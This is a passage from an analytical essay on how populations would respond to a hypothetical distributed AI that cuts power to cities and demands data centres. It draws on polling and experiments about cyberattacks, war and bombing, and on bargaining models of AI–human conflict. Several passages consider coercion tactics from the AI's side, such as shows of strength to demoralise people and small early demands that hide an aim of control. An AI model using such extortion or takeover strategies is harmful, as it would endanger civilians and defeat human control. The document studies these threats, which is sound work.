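A bigger problem for the comparison with an AI is that the report gave participants a suspect. Pischedda and colleagues accept that anger may not make people confident about who is responsible if there is no plausible culprit, but they think there usually is one. Schulzke (2018) argues in *The Politics of Attributing Blame for Cyberattacks and the Costs of Uncertainty* that people who lack information after a cyberattack rely on a few accounts from politicians and officials, and blame familiar enemies. He thinks the uncertainty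 encourages conspiracy theories over time. People can even blame an attacker when there was none. According to Georgia Tech's story, an incident at a Florida water plant became known as a major cyberattack, although an employee's mistake had caused it.

So people would probably blame someone for a blackout even if they didn't know who caused it. An AI that kept its identity secret could still face an angry public, though much of the anger might be aimed at somebody else.

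One experiment suggests that people take an attack less seriously when nobody knows who did it. Shandler, Kostyuk and Oppenheimer (2023), in *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism*, asked 3,036 people in the United States, Britain and Israel whether various cyberattacks counted as cyberterrorism. People tended not to use the label when the attacker was unknown. They were also reluctant to use it for attacks by individual hackers and hacker groups, however serious the consequences. The label matters because it makes the public more frightened and angry and lets governments use stronger powers. But these people were classifying short descriptions of attacks. In the Sons of Freedom experiment, imagining an attack on their own country made people surer about the culprit, so real victims may be much less cautious.

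### Trust in government after a cyberattack

People who can't find the attacker may instead blame their own government for failing to protect them. That blame would help an AI attacker even if nobody wanted to give in, because people who don't trust their government have less reason to believe it when it asks them to wait for repairs.

Matzkin, Shandler and Canetti (2024), in *The limits of cyberattacks in eroding political trust*, showed simulated cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to about 600 people each in the United States, Britain and Israel. Trust in the government's ability to protect people didn't fall in any of the three countries, and in the United States it rose because the attacks made people angry. This looks like a small rally effect, and it fits the idea that anger drives rallies. They were testing the common view that cyberattacks undermine public confidence in the state,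 which SWP's *Cybersecurity in the Healthcare Sector* repeats for attacks on health data.

A real attack seems to have had the opposite effect. Hackers attacked a hospital in Düsseldorf with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. The authorities congratulated themselves because the attack did no lasting physical damage. But Shandler, Dor and Canetti (2022) report in *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* that public trust in government fell sharply and stayed lower. They attribute this to anxiety about the authorities' inability to protect people.

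The two studies disagree even though Shandler and Canetti worked on both. This may be because one used a simulation and the other looked at a real failure that people had time to think about, or because of something particular to Germany. If an AI attack lasted for weeks, the German case would probably be the better guide, but it is only one attack.

### A threat with nobody behind it

Support for governments rose in many countries in the spring of 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had no attacker. This suggests that people do not rally only against an enemy.

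*Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown* summarizes several early findings. In Denmark, trust in political institutions rose during the first three weeks of lockdown, even among unemployed people, who were especially vulnerable to the economic shock. In New Zealand, trust in and satisfaction with the government rose during the first 18 days. A study of several European countries found more trust in government, more satisfaction with democracy and more people intending to vote for the governing party.

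But *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* describes a much smaller rise in France than in Austria, and links this to a more polarised response to the pandemic in France. Political division might also weaken a rally against an AI, especially if parties disagreed about whether the AI was responsible.

The rallies were also short. Trust in the Austrian government was close to normal again within a few months. In Britain, people trusted each other more during the first wave, felt more united and gave one another more practical help. According to *Social Cohesion and COVID-19*, a review of the research, almost all the indicators had returned to about their earlier levels by September 2020.

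After the first wave, trust seems to have depended more on results. *Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19* reports that in England, trust in the government's ability to control the virus was lowest around the turn of 2021, at 27.7 percent, when case numbers were highest, and highest in the second half of March, at 44.0 percent, when case numbers were lowest. Early in the pandemic, trust in Germany had risen more in areas where the health threat was more severe. The comparison is rough because the countries and questions differ, but people may trust their government at the start of a crisis and later judge it by whether the danger is shrinking. If so, a government facing an AI would have limited time to show that repairs or containment were working.

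### Solidarity, anxiety or deference

How closely the pandemic resembles an AI attack depends partly on why people rallied. They may have done so out of solidarity, anxiety, or deference to whoever was in charge.

Solidarity explains the help people gave their neighbours better than it explains their support for governments. People can stay loyal to each other while losing faith in the political system, as the title *The COVID-19 pandemic eroded system support but not social solidarity* indicates. In Britain, both solidarity and support for the government rose and then fell, so solidarity may have contributed to that support.

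The evidence for anxiety is more direct. In the Netherlands, local surges in infections made people anxious, and this led them to "rally around their political institutions as a lifebuoy", a phrase the same paper quotes. In Italy, Roccato, Colloca and colleagues surveyed 1,070 adults three times for *Coping with the COVID‐19 pandemic through institutional trust* (2021) and found that increased trust in institutions reduced anxiety. They connect this to compensatory control, the idea that people who can't control what is happening feel better if they believe some institution can.

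Compensatory control also helps explain deference. *Liberté, Égalité, Crédibilité* sets out the argument that people who feel less in control during a crisis may support more government control. There are signs of this after cyberattacks too. The longer version of the Political Violence At A Glance post on the Düsseldorf attack reports that people in these studies were willing to give up many civil liberties for security.

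Emotion may not be the only reason that support for governments rose. The researchers who studied several European countries think it rose because people considered lockdowns good and necessary. Support of this kind is more conditional, because people can withdraw it if they decide that the policy is wrong.

The pandemic therefore only partly supports the account of anger and fear. A threat without a culprit made people anxious, as the account predicts. But many of them also trusted their governments more, at least for a while, and put up with severe restrictions rather than giving up, so people can evidently bear a lot of hardship even when they have no enemy to defy.

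In 2020, people could not make a deal with the virus. They accepted restrictions because these seemed to be the way to reduce the harm. An AI attacker would give them another way to reduce it, which is to meet its demands. The fear that kept people at home during the pandemic might then make them want to accept.

An AI that makes demands would also be easier to hate than a virus. A ransom note shows that somebody is causing the harm on purpose, even if nobody knows who. The experiments suggest that people become angry without proof of who did it, as long as they have a believable suspect.

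If people were more frightened than angry, whether they held out would depend largely on their leaders. A public that turns to its government for safety might support a refusal to hand over the data centres, but it might also support handing them over if the government said that was the only way to get the water running again.

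## Whether people need some hope of winning

A government that asks people to endure months of blackouts will want to tell them that they are going to win. This may be hard to believe when the attacker is a distributed AI, and it may not be true. If people hold out only while they expect to beat the attacker, an AI could break their resolve by convincing them that they have no chance.

American polls from the Iraq war suggest that people stop accepting losses when they stop expecting success. Experiments in Ukraine suggest that people defending their own country refuse some concessions almost regardless of the consequences. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because most Ukrainians also expected to win.

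### Expected success and the war in Iraq

Since Vietnam, American policymakers have worried that the public will turn against any war in which many soldiers die. *Success Matters* (Feaver, Gelpi and Reifler, 2005) argued that the public's tolerance for deaths depends on whether people think the war is right and, most of all, on whether they think it will succeed. In an earlier book, Feaver and Gelpi had called the public "defeat phobic, not casualty phobic".

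As part of their evidence, they compared President Bush's approval ratings with American deaths in Iraq between March 2003 and October 2004, and found that deaths did the most political damage when the war seemed to be going badly. During the invasion, approval rose even though soldiers were dying. It fell steadily as deaths mounted during the occupation, once an insurgency had begun. After the United States handed sovereignty to an Iraqi government, soldiers kept dying at the same rate, but approval stayed around 50 percent.

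The political scientist Louis Klarevas objected that Americans had turned against the Iraq War while most still expected to win. In a 2006 exchange of letters (Klarevas, Gelpi and Reifler, *Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War*), he cites a poll in which 60 percent thought the United States would win, and several later polls in which about 54 percent expected success. In the same months, around 60 percent disapproved of Bush's handling of the war. Klarevas thinks people weigh the cause against the losses. Americans tolerated hundreds of thousands of deaths in the Second World War because so much was at stake, but no more than a few dozen in Somalia.

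Gelpi and Reifler replied that their claim was about how the two opinions move together. The share of people expecting success had fallen by about 10 points since October 2004, and disapproval had risen by about as much. They added that people can dislike how a president runs a war without wanting to quit. In June 2006, on the question in this debate that comes closest to measuring resolve, 50 percent wanted to keep troops in Iraq until the situation was stable, while 47 percent wanted them home as soon as possible.

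It is harder to show that optimism *causes* tolerance. Adam Berinsky and James Druckman, also political scientists, objected that people may predict success because they already support the war. Someone who trusted Bush might approve of the war and expect victory for that reason alone, so the two answers would be correlated even if expectations had no influence on support. In an article summarised on the political science website Good Authority, Berinsky uses data from the Second World War and Iraq to challenge the idea that success and failure on the battlefield drive support.

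Baum and Groeling (2010) argue in *Reality Asserts Itself* that politicians' rhetoric and events on the ground both affect opinion. They argue that politicians have the most influence early in a conflict, when they know much more than the public does, and that events matter more later.

If Feaver and colleagues are right, an AI trying to demoralise people could gain a lot from a show of strength, such as switching the power off again an hour after engineers had restored it. If optimism is instead mostly a by-product of support, the same show of strength would achieve much less.

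Iraq was a war of choice in another country. Americans who gave up on it could bring the troops home and carry on with their lives. Most of them had a small *V* in *p* × *V* > *H*, so even a modest fall in *p* could reverse the inequality. People under attack at home may have much more to lose by conceding.

### What Ukrainians refuse at almost any cost

For *At any cost*, Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon (2024) ran a conjoint experiment with 1,160 Ukrainians in July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion. They asked people to imagine that President Zelensky's team was considering strategies for the next three months, and to choose between two at a time. The strategies varied randomly in the territory Ukraine would give up, the deaths and nuclear risk it would face, and the political outcome.

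They repeated the experiment between December 2024 and January 2025 with 2,580 people. Half saw the original version, and the rest saw a harsher one that covered a whole year and had far more military deaths and a higher risk of a nuclear strike.

| Feature | Original version (three months) | Harsher version (one year) |
|---|---|---|
| Territory recognised as Russian | None; Crimea; Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk | The same |
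| Civilian deaths | 6,000; 12,000; 24,000 | The same |
| Military deaths | 6,000; 12,000; 24,000 | 40,000; 80,000; 160,000 |
| Risk of a Russian nuclear strike | 0%; 5%; 15% | 5%; 10%; 45% |
| Likely outcome | Full autonomy; neutrality outside the EU and NATO; a Russian-controlled government | The same |

In 2022, people were 36 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy that led to a Russian-controlled government than one that led to full autonomy. They were 20 points less likely to choose a strategy that gave up Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk than one that gave up nothing. The deaths and the nuclear risk had much smaller effects. When only one of the two strategies led to a Russian-controlled government, 79 percent chose the other one. About half would have chosen it if the outcome had made no difference to them.

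The researchers call this categorical resistance, meaning that people reject an outcome whatever the consequences. In an article that Asia Times republished from The Conversation, they estimated how much harm would put people off as strongly as Russian control did. It would take about 12 million additional civilian deaths, or more military deaths than Ukraine had people, or the certainty of a nuclear attack. This is best read as an illustration, since 12 million is 500 times the highest number of civilian deaths that the experiment showed to participants.

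People put much more weight on keeping deaths and nuclear risk down when both strategies offered the same territory and political outcome than when independence or territory was also at stake. They had evidently read the death tolls, which counts against the idea that they ignored them because large numbers on a screen mean little to them.

Two and a half years later, Ukrainians' opposition to Russian control had barely changed, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026) report in *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* The prospect of Russian control made people about 31 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy, and 76 or 77 percent, depending on the version, rejected Russian control when they could. The harsher version gave much the same results as the original. The one clear exception was that a 45 percent risk of a nuclear strike put people off slightly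 more than a 15 percent risk.

People had become less opposed to smaller concessions. They were now only 12 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy if it gave up all three territories, and they also objected less to neutrality. Among choices that didn't involve Russian control, 65 percent were for keeping all of Ukraine's territory, down from 72 percent.

An AI could take advantage of this difference. People who would never let it govern them might still hand over a few data centres, especially after a long and tiring attack, and the AI could then ask for more. The Ukrainian results suggest that people would resist most strongly when they saw that a demand would put the attacker in charge, so a sensible AI would avoid making such a demand early.

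Another result gives little support to the rally logic. Ukrainians whom the war had affected more were less opposed to territorial and political concessions than others, though no more sensitive to the harms of fighting. Opinion also hadn't shifted further in places with more shelling. Dill and colleagues note that some people may have hardened while others softened, which would leave the average unchanged.

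### Each strategy came with a promised outcome

Every strategy in these experiments came with a likely outcome, so the results don't show that Ukrainians would resist without hope of winning. Someone who chose full autonomy with 24,000 civilian deaths over Russian control with 6,000 accepted 18,000 more deaths, but for an outcome the description said Ukraine would probably get. Nobody had to choose between a settlement and a war that Ukraine would lose anyway.

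In the inequality, the experiment holds *p* close to 1, so participants compare *V* with *H*. Suppose someone values independence at 100, on any scale, and the harm they could avoid by conceding counts for 10 on the same scale. They hold out if they expect resistance to succeed, but concede if they give it a 5 percent chance, because 5 percent of 100 is only 5. The experiment would record the same answer from this person whatever chance they would have given resistance themselves, because it told them the outcome.

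Outside the experiment, most Ukrainians were hopeful. The 2026 paper cites a separate poll by the International Republican Institute, an American democracy organisation, in which 88 percent of respondents still believed in late 2024 that Ukraine would win, down from 97 percent at the beginning of the invasion.

The results are still relevant when people have only weak hope. If people put almost unlimited value on not living under an attacker's control, even a small chance of avoiding it justifies a great deal of suffering. An AI would then have to persuade them that they had no chance at all, which is much harder than persuading them that the odds were bad. People rarely know that a cause is hopeless, and they have good reason to distrust an attacker who tells them so.

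Some people may also value refusal for its own sake. Call this value *R*. Holding out then makes sense as long as

*p* × *V* + *R* > *H*.

*R* doesn't depend on success, so only *R* remains when *p* falls to zero. A person might refuse to obey a murderer even if refusing achieves nothing.

Some evidence suggests that many Ukrainians think in a way that could give them a large *R*. Civil War Paths' *What do Ukrainians Think About the Prospects for a Peaceful Settlement* distinguishes people who see the war mainly as an injustice from those who see it mainly as something to survive. These outlooks seem hard to change through messaging after long exposure to war. But people who see the war as an injustice may also expect justice to win, so the distinction doesn't isolate *R* either. A better experiment would vary the chance of success directly and include strategies that were almost certain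 to fail.

### Hope and endurance during the war

Ukrainian opinion has also changed with the course of the fighting. Getmansky, Grushetsky and colleagues (2025), in *Red lines versus negotiables*, asked people in 2022 how much Ukraine's military success owed to its own soldiers and how much to the poor quality of the Russian army. The researchers treated giving more of the credit to Ukrainian soldiers as a sign of greater optimism, and people who gave that answer were less willing to support a peace agreement.

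The agreement would have stopped the violence, returned Russian forces to the lines they held before the invasion and made Russia recognise Ukraine as an independent country. About 60 percent supported it in July 2022. By May 2023, when Ukrainians had high hopes for a coming counteroffensive, support had fallen to about 50 percent. The counteroffensive then stalled. In polls that Getmansky and colleagues cite, support for negotiating with Russia rose from 33 percent in May to 42 percent in November, and support for giving up territory rose from 10 percent in May to 19 percent in December.

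This is what we would expect if hope sustains resolve, but other things also changed in those months, including how many people had suffered. Over two weeks in July 2022, people who saw more violence became somewhat more willing to consider concessions, including a smaller army and no EU membership. But in May 2023, people who knew an above-average number of those killed were 5.6 points less likely to support an agreement. Violence may make people more open to concessions at first, then less open once they have lost friends and relatives. The researchers couldn't separate that effect from the effect of optimism.

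Even after the counteroffensive failed, more than 80 percent of Ukrainians did not support giving up territory. Disappointment made some people more willing to settle, but it didn't cause a general collapse of resolve.

In October 2026, 62 percent of Ukrainians told the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) that they would endure the war for as long as it takes. That share had risen even as the United States eased sanctions on Russia and cut the intelligence it gave Ukraine, according to Mukhina's *Most Ukrainians reject giving Russia all of Donbas* (2026). Hope for a quick end doesn't explain this willingness, since only 10 percent expected the war to end in 2026, according to Regionews.UA's *Скільки ще українці готові терпіти війну* (2026), and 56 percent didn't expect it to end before the second half of 2027.

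The share fell to 55 percent in the institute's next survey, of 1,026 people in government-held Ukraine between 21 November and 2 December (Grushetskyi, 2026, *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace*). According to h.ua's *Готовність терпіти війну знизилася до 55%* (2026), a Ukrainian news summary, KIIS linked growing uncertainty to Russian attacks on civilians, politics at home and abroad, and the start of winter, with its cold and power cuts. The fall was especially steep in Kyiv, from 76 to 63 percent, while the share rose in the east. The regional samples were small, so part of the change could be chance.

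The Kyiv figures suggest that an AI attacking power grids might make people less willing to endure. But many of those who stopped saying they would endure seem to have become undecided rather than in favor of a settlement. The share of undecided people in Kyiv rose from 7 to 22 percent. Nationwide, 61 percent still rejected giving Russia all of Donbas in exchange for security guarantees, while 33 percent would accept it.

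Only 16 percent thought the American-backed peace talks would bring a lasting peace. People can lose hope in a settlement as well as in victory, and those who expect the enemy to break any agreement have less reason to concede. People may therefore hold out partly because they expect little from a settlement.

People can also feel hope without expecting things to go well. In a 2023 survey by OPORA, a Ukrainian civic organisation, 59 percent said they felt hope about the country's future, but only 33 percent felt optimism and 42 percent felt anxiety. OPORA found that negative feelings about the future went together with willingness to end the war quickly on any terms. As with Iraq, the survey can't show which came first. But if this kind of hope is enough to keep people resisting, an AI would have to do more than make them pessimistic to get them to give in.

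### Bombed cities with and without hope

German civilians in the Second World War carried on long after victory had become unlikely, which makes them an obvious test. As Allied bombing grew heavier in 1943, the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, promised them retaliation with new weapons. According to the regime's secret reports on public opinion, many people put their hopes in these weapons. The first V-1 flying bombs hit England in June 1944 and briefly raised German spirits. But the Allies kept bombing and advancing, and the hope soon faded.

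Germany fought on until May 1945. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey questioned German civilians after the war and concluded that they had lost faith in victory and in their leaders, yet kept working efficiently while they had the means. They may have carried on out of fear and a lack of alternatives rather than resolve. The Survey stressed the power of the police state. Courts sentenced people to death for defeatism, and many Germans feared what Soviet troops would do to them. The Allies demanded unconditional surrender, so ordinary people had no terms to accept, and they could not safely ask for any.

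There is also direct evidence that bombing made some Germans turn against the regime. *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance*, by the economist Maja Adena and colleagues, combines records of treason trials with data on the bombing of more than 900 towns and cities. The Allies chose their targets, so simply comparing heavily and lightly bombed towns would be misleading. The researchers instead used variation in the weather, which affected where bombs fell but had no obvious connection with local politics. Places bombed more heavily because of the weather had noticeably more opposition.

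Resistance was also higher where people had access to BBC radio, especially in places the Allies bombed. German fighter pilots performed worse after raids on their home cities. One plausible reading is that bombing showed people the regime couldn't protect them, while the BBC told them the regime was losing. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of losing hope, and treason trials are an imperfect measure of dissent, since the police may have watched people more closely in bombed towns. The opposition also didn't make Germany surrender. Still, the study undermines the idea that bombing civilians reliably unites them behind their rulers.

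London in the last winter of the war was almost the reverse case. Its people had no defence against the V-2 rocket but every reason to expect victory. The first V-2 hit the city on 8 September 1944. V-2s flew faster than sound, so they arrived without warning, and nobody could shoot them down. For two months the British government said nothing publicly about them. Rumours blamed exploding gas mains, and Londoners joked about flying gas pipes. The rockets killed more than 2,700 people in Britain before the last one fell in March 1945.

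Londoners were tired and frightened, but no serious peace movement appeared. The Allies had freed Paris two weeks before the first rocket landed, and their armies were closing in on Germany. Londoners expected the war to end soon, so they could endure an attack they couldn't stop.

The rocket attacks on London partly resembled an attack by a distributed AI. German crews fired from mobile launchers, many hidden in and around The Hague in the occupied Netherlands, and Allied aircraft struggled to find them. In March 1945, British bombers aiming at launch sites there hit a residential district by mistake and killed more than 500 Dutch people. But Londoners knew that armies could capture the launch area. An AI's victims would need a similar reason for hope, such as steady progress in cutting it off from the machines it uses.

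People who have neither a defence nor much prospect of help may surrender, as the Dutch did in 1940. Germany invaded the Netherlands on 10 May. Four days later, German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam while officers were still negotiating the city's surrender. The bombing killed about 850 people and left around 80,000 homeless. The city gave in, and the Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht in the same way. That evening the Dutch commander, General Winkelman, decided to surrender almost all his forces.

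The threat to Utrecht certainly mattered, but the Dutch were already losing. German troops had broken through their main defences, the Dutch air force had hardly any aircraft left, and French help had failed to arrive in strength. If Winkelman fought on, he could expect more cities to burn and then defeat anyway. In the terms of the inequality, *H* was high and *p* was close to zero, so we can't tell from this case whether the bombing would have worked on a country that still had a good chance of winning.

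We also can't learn much about the Dutch public from the surrender, because a general made the decision within hours. The government and the queen had already left for London, where they carried on the war. The surrender ended the fighting at home but didn't determine how people would behave under occupation.

Of these three cases, only the German one comes close to resistance without hope, and the German state punished people who wanted to stop resisting. A democratic government facing an AI could not compel its people in the same way, and probably shouldn't want to.

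### Victory, rescue and outlasting the attacker

People in these cases hoped for different things, and an AI attack would not threaten all of them equally.

Hope of *victory* is the belief that your side can defeat the attacker. Goebbels offered Germans a version of it, and Ukrainians had it before the 2023 counteroffensive. Victory over an AI might mean destroying every copy, but containing it well enough to prevent serious harm would also count. If copies are running in dozens of countries, people in one city may not believe their government can do either.

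Hope of *rescue* is the belief that someone else will defeat the attacker. The Dutch had little of it on 14 May 1940, but could regain some while Britain, and later the Soviet Union and the United States, kept fighting. If an AI blacked out one city, its people could hope for rescue by places that still had power. If the AI attacked everywhere at once, there would be no unharmed outsiders, although other AI systems might still help to find and stop it.

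Hope of *outlasting* the attacker is the belief that the harm will end, or become bearable, before you have to give in, even if nobody defeats the attacker. Many Ukrainians who expected years more of war still said they would endure it, and some of them may have had this hope. Victory and rescue mainly raise *p*, people's chance of keeping what the attacker wants, while outlasting lowers *H*, because conceding saves people less if the worst will soon be over anyway.

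An AI doesn't get tired or homesick and has no voters who might demand peace, but people can still outlast its attacks if those attacks stop working. Engineers can repair a grid, run it by hand or install equipment that the AI can't reach, and each of these shortens the harm whether or not anybody finds the AI. After the arson in Berlin, residents needed confidence in the repair crews more than in the police.

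Rotterdam also differs from an AI that demands data centres because the German army could take the city without Dutch consent, so refusing would not have kept it free for long. An AI that could seize the data centres would have little reason to bargain for them. If it needs people to hand them over, people keep the data centres for as long as they refuse, and *p* may be high even when nobody knows how to destroy the AI. Their difficulty would be bearing the blackouts, and a government could help by providing water, heating and a believable date for repairs.

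## Whether giving in would buy safety

Suppose the people of a city can no longer bear a blackout and want their government to hand over the data centres. They still need assurance that the power will come back and stay on, and an AI that nobody can find or punish may be unable to give them that assurance.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

In the chapter *The Art of Commitment* of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling writes that "One more step and I shoot" stops a man only if he also believes that he will be safe standing still. In another chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, he writes that the prospect of certain death may stun a victim but "gives him no choice".

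An attacker's promise to leave people alone if they comply is easier to believe when the threat is meant to stop them from doing something than when it is meant to make them do something. A guard who holds his fire while people stay behind a line shows every day that he keeps his word. But someone who demands that they move back a mile can't show in advance that he won't then demand a second mile. Schelling thought that perhaps only a long record of keeping one's word could show this. An AI that demands data centres would likewise find it hard to show that it won't demand more.

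An AI attacker has one advantage over a bomber. For coercion to work, the attacker has to be able to stop the harm when the victim complies, and an AI might be able to restore a city's power in an afternoon. That would show it can end the blackout, but it could just as easily start another one.

People often believe promises because breaking them has consequences. Customers sue, allies leave and cheated partners take revenge. An attacker that nobody can punish faces few of these consequences, so its promises are hard to believe for the same reason that threats against it are empty. It could try to make its promises more believable, for example by telling governments where some of its copies run, but it would then lose part of its protection.

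Powerful states face a related problem, which Pauly (2025) calls the assurance dilemma in *When Do Threats Work?*, the introduction to a book on coercion. Whatever a coercer does to make its threat more believable tends to make targets doubt its promise to spare them if they comply. This may be one reason why stronger states have got what they demanded only 36 percent of the time. After the Gulf War, Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". He expected sanctions either way, so he stopped making concessions.

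A coercer can also break its promise without meaning to. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of the same book, describes how the German commander at Rotterdam in 1940 tried to call off the bombers, but his order reached the air base too late. Other parties, whom Pauly calls spoilers, can also cause harm. Pauly argues that victims will not concede to one coercer if they expect another to punish them anyway.

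If a distributed AI agrees to a deal, some of its own copies could break it. If the copies all share one goal and stay in touch, a promise from one may bind the rest. But if some have changed or lost contact, the copy that negotiates may be unable to stop the others. A government would have trouble telling which kind of AI it was dealing with.

### Goldstein's bargaining analysis

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) explains why AI and humanity might fail to make a deal even when both would gain from one. He considers AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as people. He writes about war in general rather than threats against civilians, but a government deciding whether to concede faces the same obstacles.

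He uses a standard model in which two sides divide a pot of resources. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but the war destroys part of the pot. If each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original pot from fighting. Both would therefore do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 0.4. On this model, sensible enemies should usually settle.

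An *information failure*, a disagreement about who would win, can prevent a settlement. If people and the AI both think they have a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from fighting, and no split can give both of them 56 percent. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI because test scores don't translate into odds of victory, there has never been a war of this kind to learn from, and AI systems can behave unpredictably in new situations. Each side also has a reason to bluff. Many people may put their own chances near 100 percent because they assume an AI could never be a serious opponent.

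In a blackout, this uncertainty could lead people to reject a deal because they underestimate the AI, or to hand over the data centres to an AI that could not have kept the power off for another week.

*Shifting power* is a bigger obstacle, because it would remain even if both sides knew everything about each other. A bargain reflects how strong the two sides are when they make it. If the AI will be much stronger next year, it will be able to demand better terms then, so people who expect this have little reason to make concessions for peace now. They may even prefer to fight while they still have a chance. Goldstein expects AIs to grow stronger, sometimes in sudden jumps, as developers give them more data and computing power, and perhaps as the AIs improve themselves. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous, because rational enemies may be able to adjust their bargains to gradual change.

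*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a more recent model and reaches a similar conclusion about peaceful agreements. Unless the two sides can bind themselves in advance, they bargain again in the second period, when the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power may all have changed. An agreement that both sides keep can still leave people worse off than the model's baseline if the AI does not care about them and has strong bargaining power. This can happen even if the AI depends on them completely.

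Some bargains shift power by themselves. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights, which would give whoever held them a decisive advantage, so the two sides could not safely trade them for peace. He expects the same problem over whether AIs may improve themselves and whether people may keep an off-switch. Data centres seem an even clearer case, because handing them over gives the AI more computing power for its next demand and leaves the government with less to bargain with.

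The last obstacle is *missing focal points*. A focal point is an obvious stopping place that each side expects the other to respect, such as a river, a border or the rule against using nuclear weapons. Goldstein illustrates why these matter with a simple game:

| | AI fights a total war | AI fights a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **People fight a total war** | 0.1 each | People 0.3, AI 0 |
| **People fight a limited war** | People 0, AI 0.3 | 0.4 each |

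Both sides do best if both hold back. But on these numbers, it makes sense for either side to hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. That confidence usually comes from focal points. Armies may spare each other's civilians partly because each has civilians of its own to protect. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, so people would have nothing equivalent to spare in return. Its computers may also be in human cities.

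Because there are no focal points, a government thinking of giving in cannot easily tell where the demands would end. An army that wants a province may stop at the river, but an AI that wants computing power has no obvious reason to stop after three data centres rather than thirty. Goldstein suggests creating limits deliberately, for instance by giving AIs a territory of their own or publishing a list that matches each human city to a cluster of computers. Both ideas would give an AI something definite to lose, but people would have to set them up before an attack, and a hidden AI might not cooperate.

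### Whether an AI could earn trust

An AI could, however, build a record of keeping its word. If it planned to make demands of many governments, it would have reason to keep its promises to the first. It could also trade in small steps, restoring one district for each data centre handed over, so that neither side lost much if the other cheated.

This would probably work for a while, but a good reputation is useful only to someone who expects to need it again. The supplement *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, published online for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that people have a sense of honour that often makes them keep a promise even after the other side can do nothing more for them. The usual explanation is that our ancestors dealt with the same people again and again. An AI could understand why a good reputation is useful without having any such feeling, and would then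 keep its promises only while doing so benefited it. If each data centre made it less dependent on people, keeping its promises would bring it closer to the point where it could stop keeping them.

An attacker's record can also mislead. LockBit, a ransomware gang, promised to delete stolen data once its victims paid. Many advisers recommended paying, reasoning that the gang had a strong financial reason to keep its word. When police seized its systems in February 2024, they found that the gang had kept the data, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, concludes that the victims had relied on a promise they could never check.

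An AI might be better than a gang at making promises that people can check. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects developers to have incentives to build systems that can make credible commitments, for example to erase private information. Such a system might carry out its side of a deal automatically once conditions were met. But the same ability would make its threats more believable, and the paper warns that it could enable extortion. A distributed AI's promises would also be hard to check, because inspecting one copy doesn't reveal what the others will do.

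A bad record need not rule out a deal either. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 after Britain and the United States had spent months reassuring it that they would not attack if it did. In 2011 their air power helped overthrow its leader, Muammar Qaddafi. Yet Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, which Pauly attributes partly to other kinds of reassurance, such as separating the nuclear demands from those about missiles and foreign policy. People under attack could therefore distrust an AI and still decide that its offer was worth the risk.

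### How much trust is enough

The inequality *p* × *V* > *H* hid this question inside *H*, the harm that conceding would spare people. A fuller version separates it out. Holding out is better if

*p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × *L* − *c* > *q* × *S* + (1 − *q*) × *B*.

On the left, *p* is still the chance of winning, *V* is the value of winning, *L* is the value of losing after resisting, and *c* is the cost of resisting. On the right, *q* is the chance that the AI keeps the deal, *S* is the value of a deal it keeps, and *B* is the value of a deal it breaks.

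Let *V* = 100, *L* = 10, *c* = 15, *S* = 60 and *B* = −20. These invented numbers describe a plausible case in which a kept deal is much better than losing and much worse than winning, and a broken deal is worst of all. If people have a 30 percent chance of winning, holding out is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 − 15 = 22. Conceding is worth 60*q* − 20(1 − *q*), or 80*q* − 20. Holding out is better when *q* is below 42 ÷ 80, or about 0.53.

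| Chance of winning (*p*) | Value of holding out | Hold out if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 22 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 58 | 0.98 |

So people with a fair chance of winning should refuse even if the AI is about as likely as not to keep the deal. More surprisingly, people with no chance of winning (top row) should still refuse if they think the AI is less than 19 percent likely to keep it.

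That result depends on *B* being so low. With no hope of winning, resistance is worth *L* − *c* = −5, which is bad but still better than the −20 of a broken deal. Suppose instead that a broken deal left people exactly where losing would, so that *B* was 10. Conceding would then be worth at least 10 however little they trusted the AI, and hopeless resistance would never pay. Distrust alone can't justify fighting a hopeless battle. It does so only if conceding is likely to leave people worse off than losing, even after counting what the resistance cost them. (Those who value refusal for its own sake can add that to the left-hand side.)

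It is hard to say whether people would be worse off if they gave in and were cheated or if they resisted and lost. Handing over data centres could make the AI strong enough to impose something worse than the blackout, while people who resisted and lost might at least have damaged it or given other countries time to prepare. But an AI that had to fight might wreck the power grid permanently, which would make losing worse than being cheated.

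A more painful attack also strengthens the case for conceding. If the blackout is severe enough to raise *c* from 15 to 40, people with a 30 percent chance of winning should hold out only when *q* is below about 0.21, and people with no chance should always concede. Pauly likewise argues that targets accept a bigger risk of being punished despite conceding when the threatened punishment is worse. But a crueller attack may also lower *q*, since people will wonder what else the AI is willing to do.

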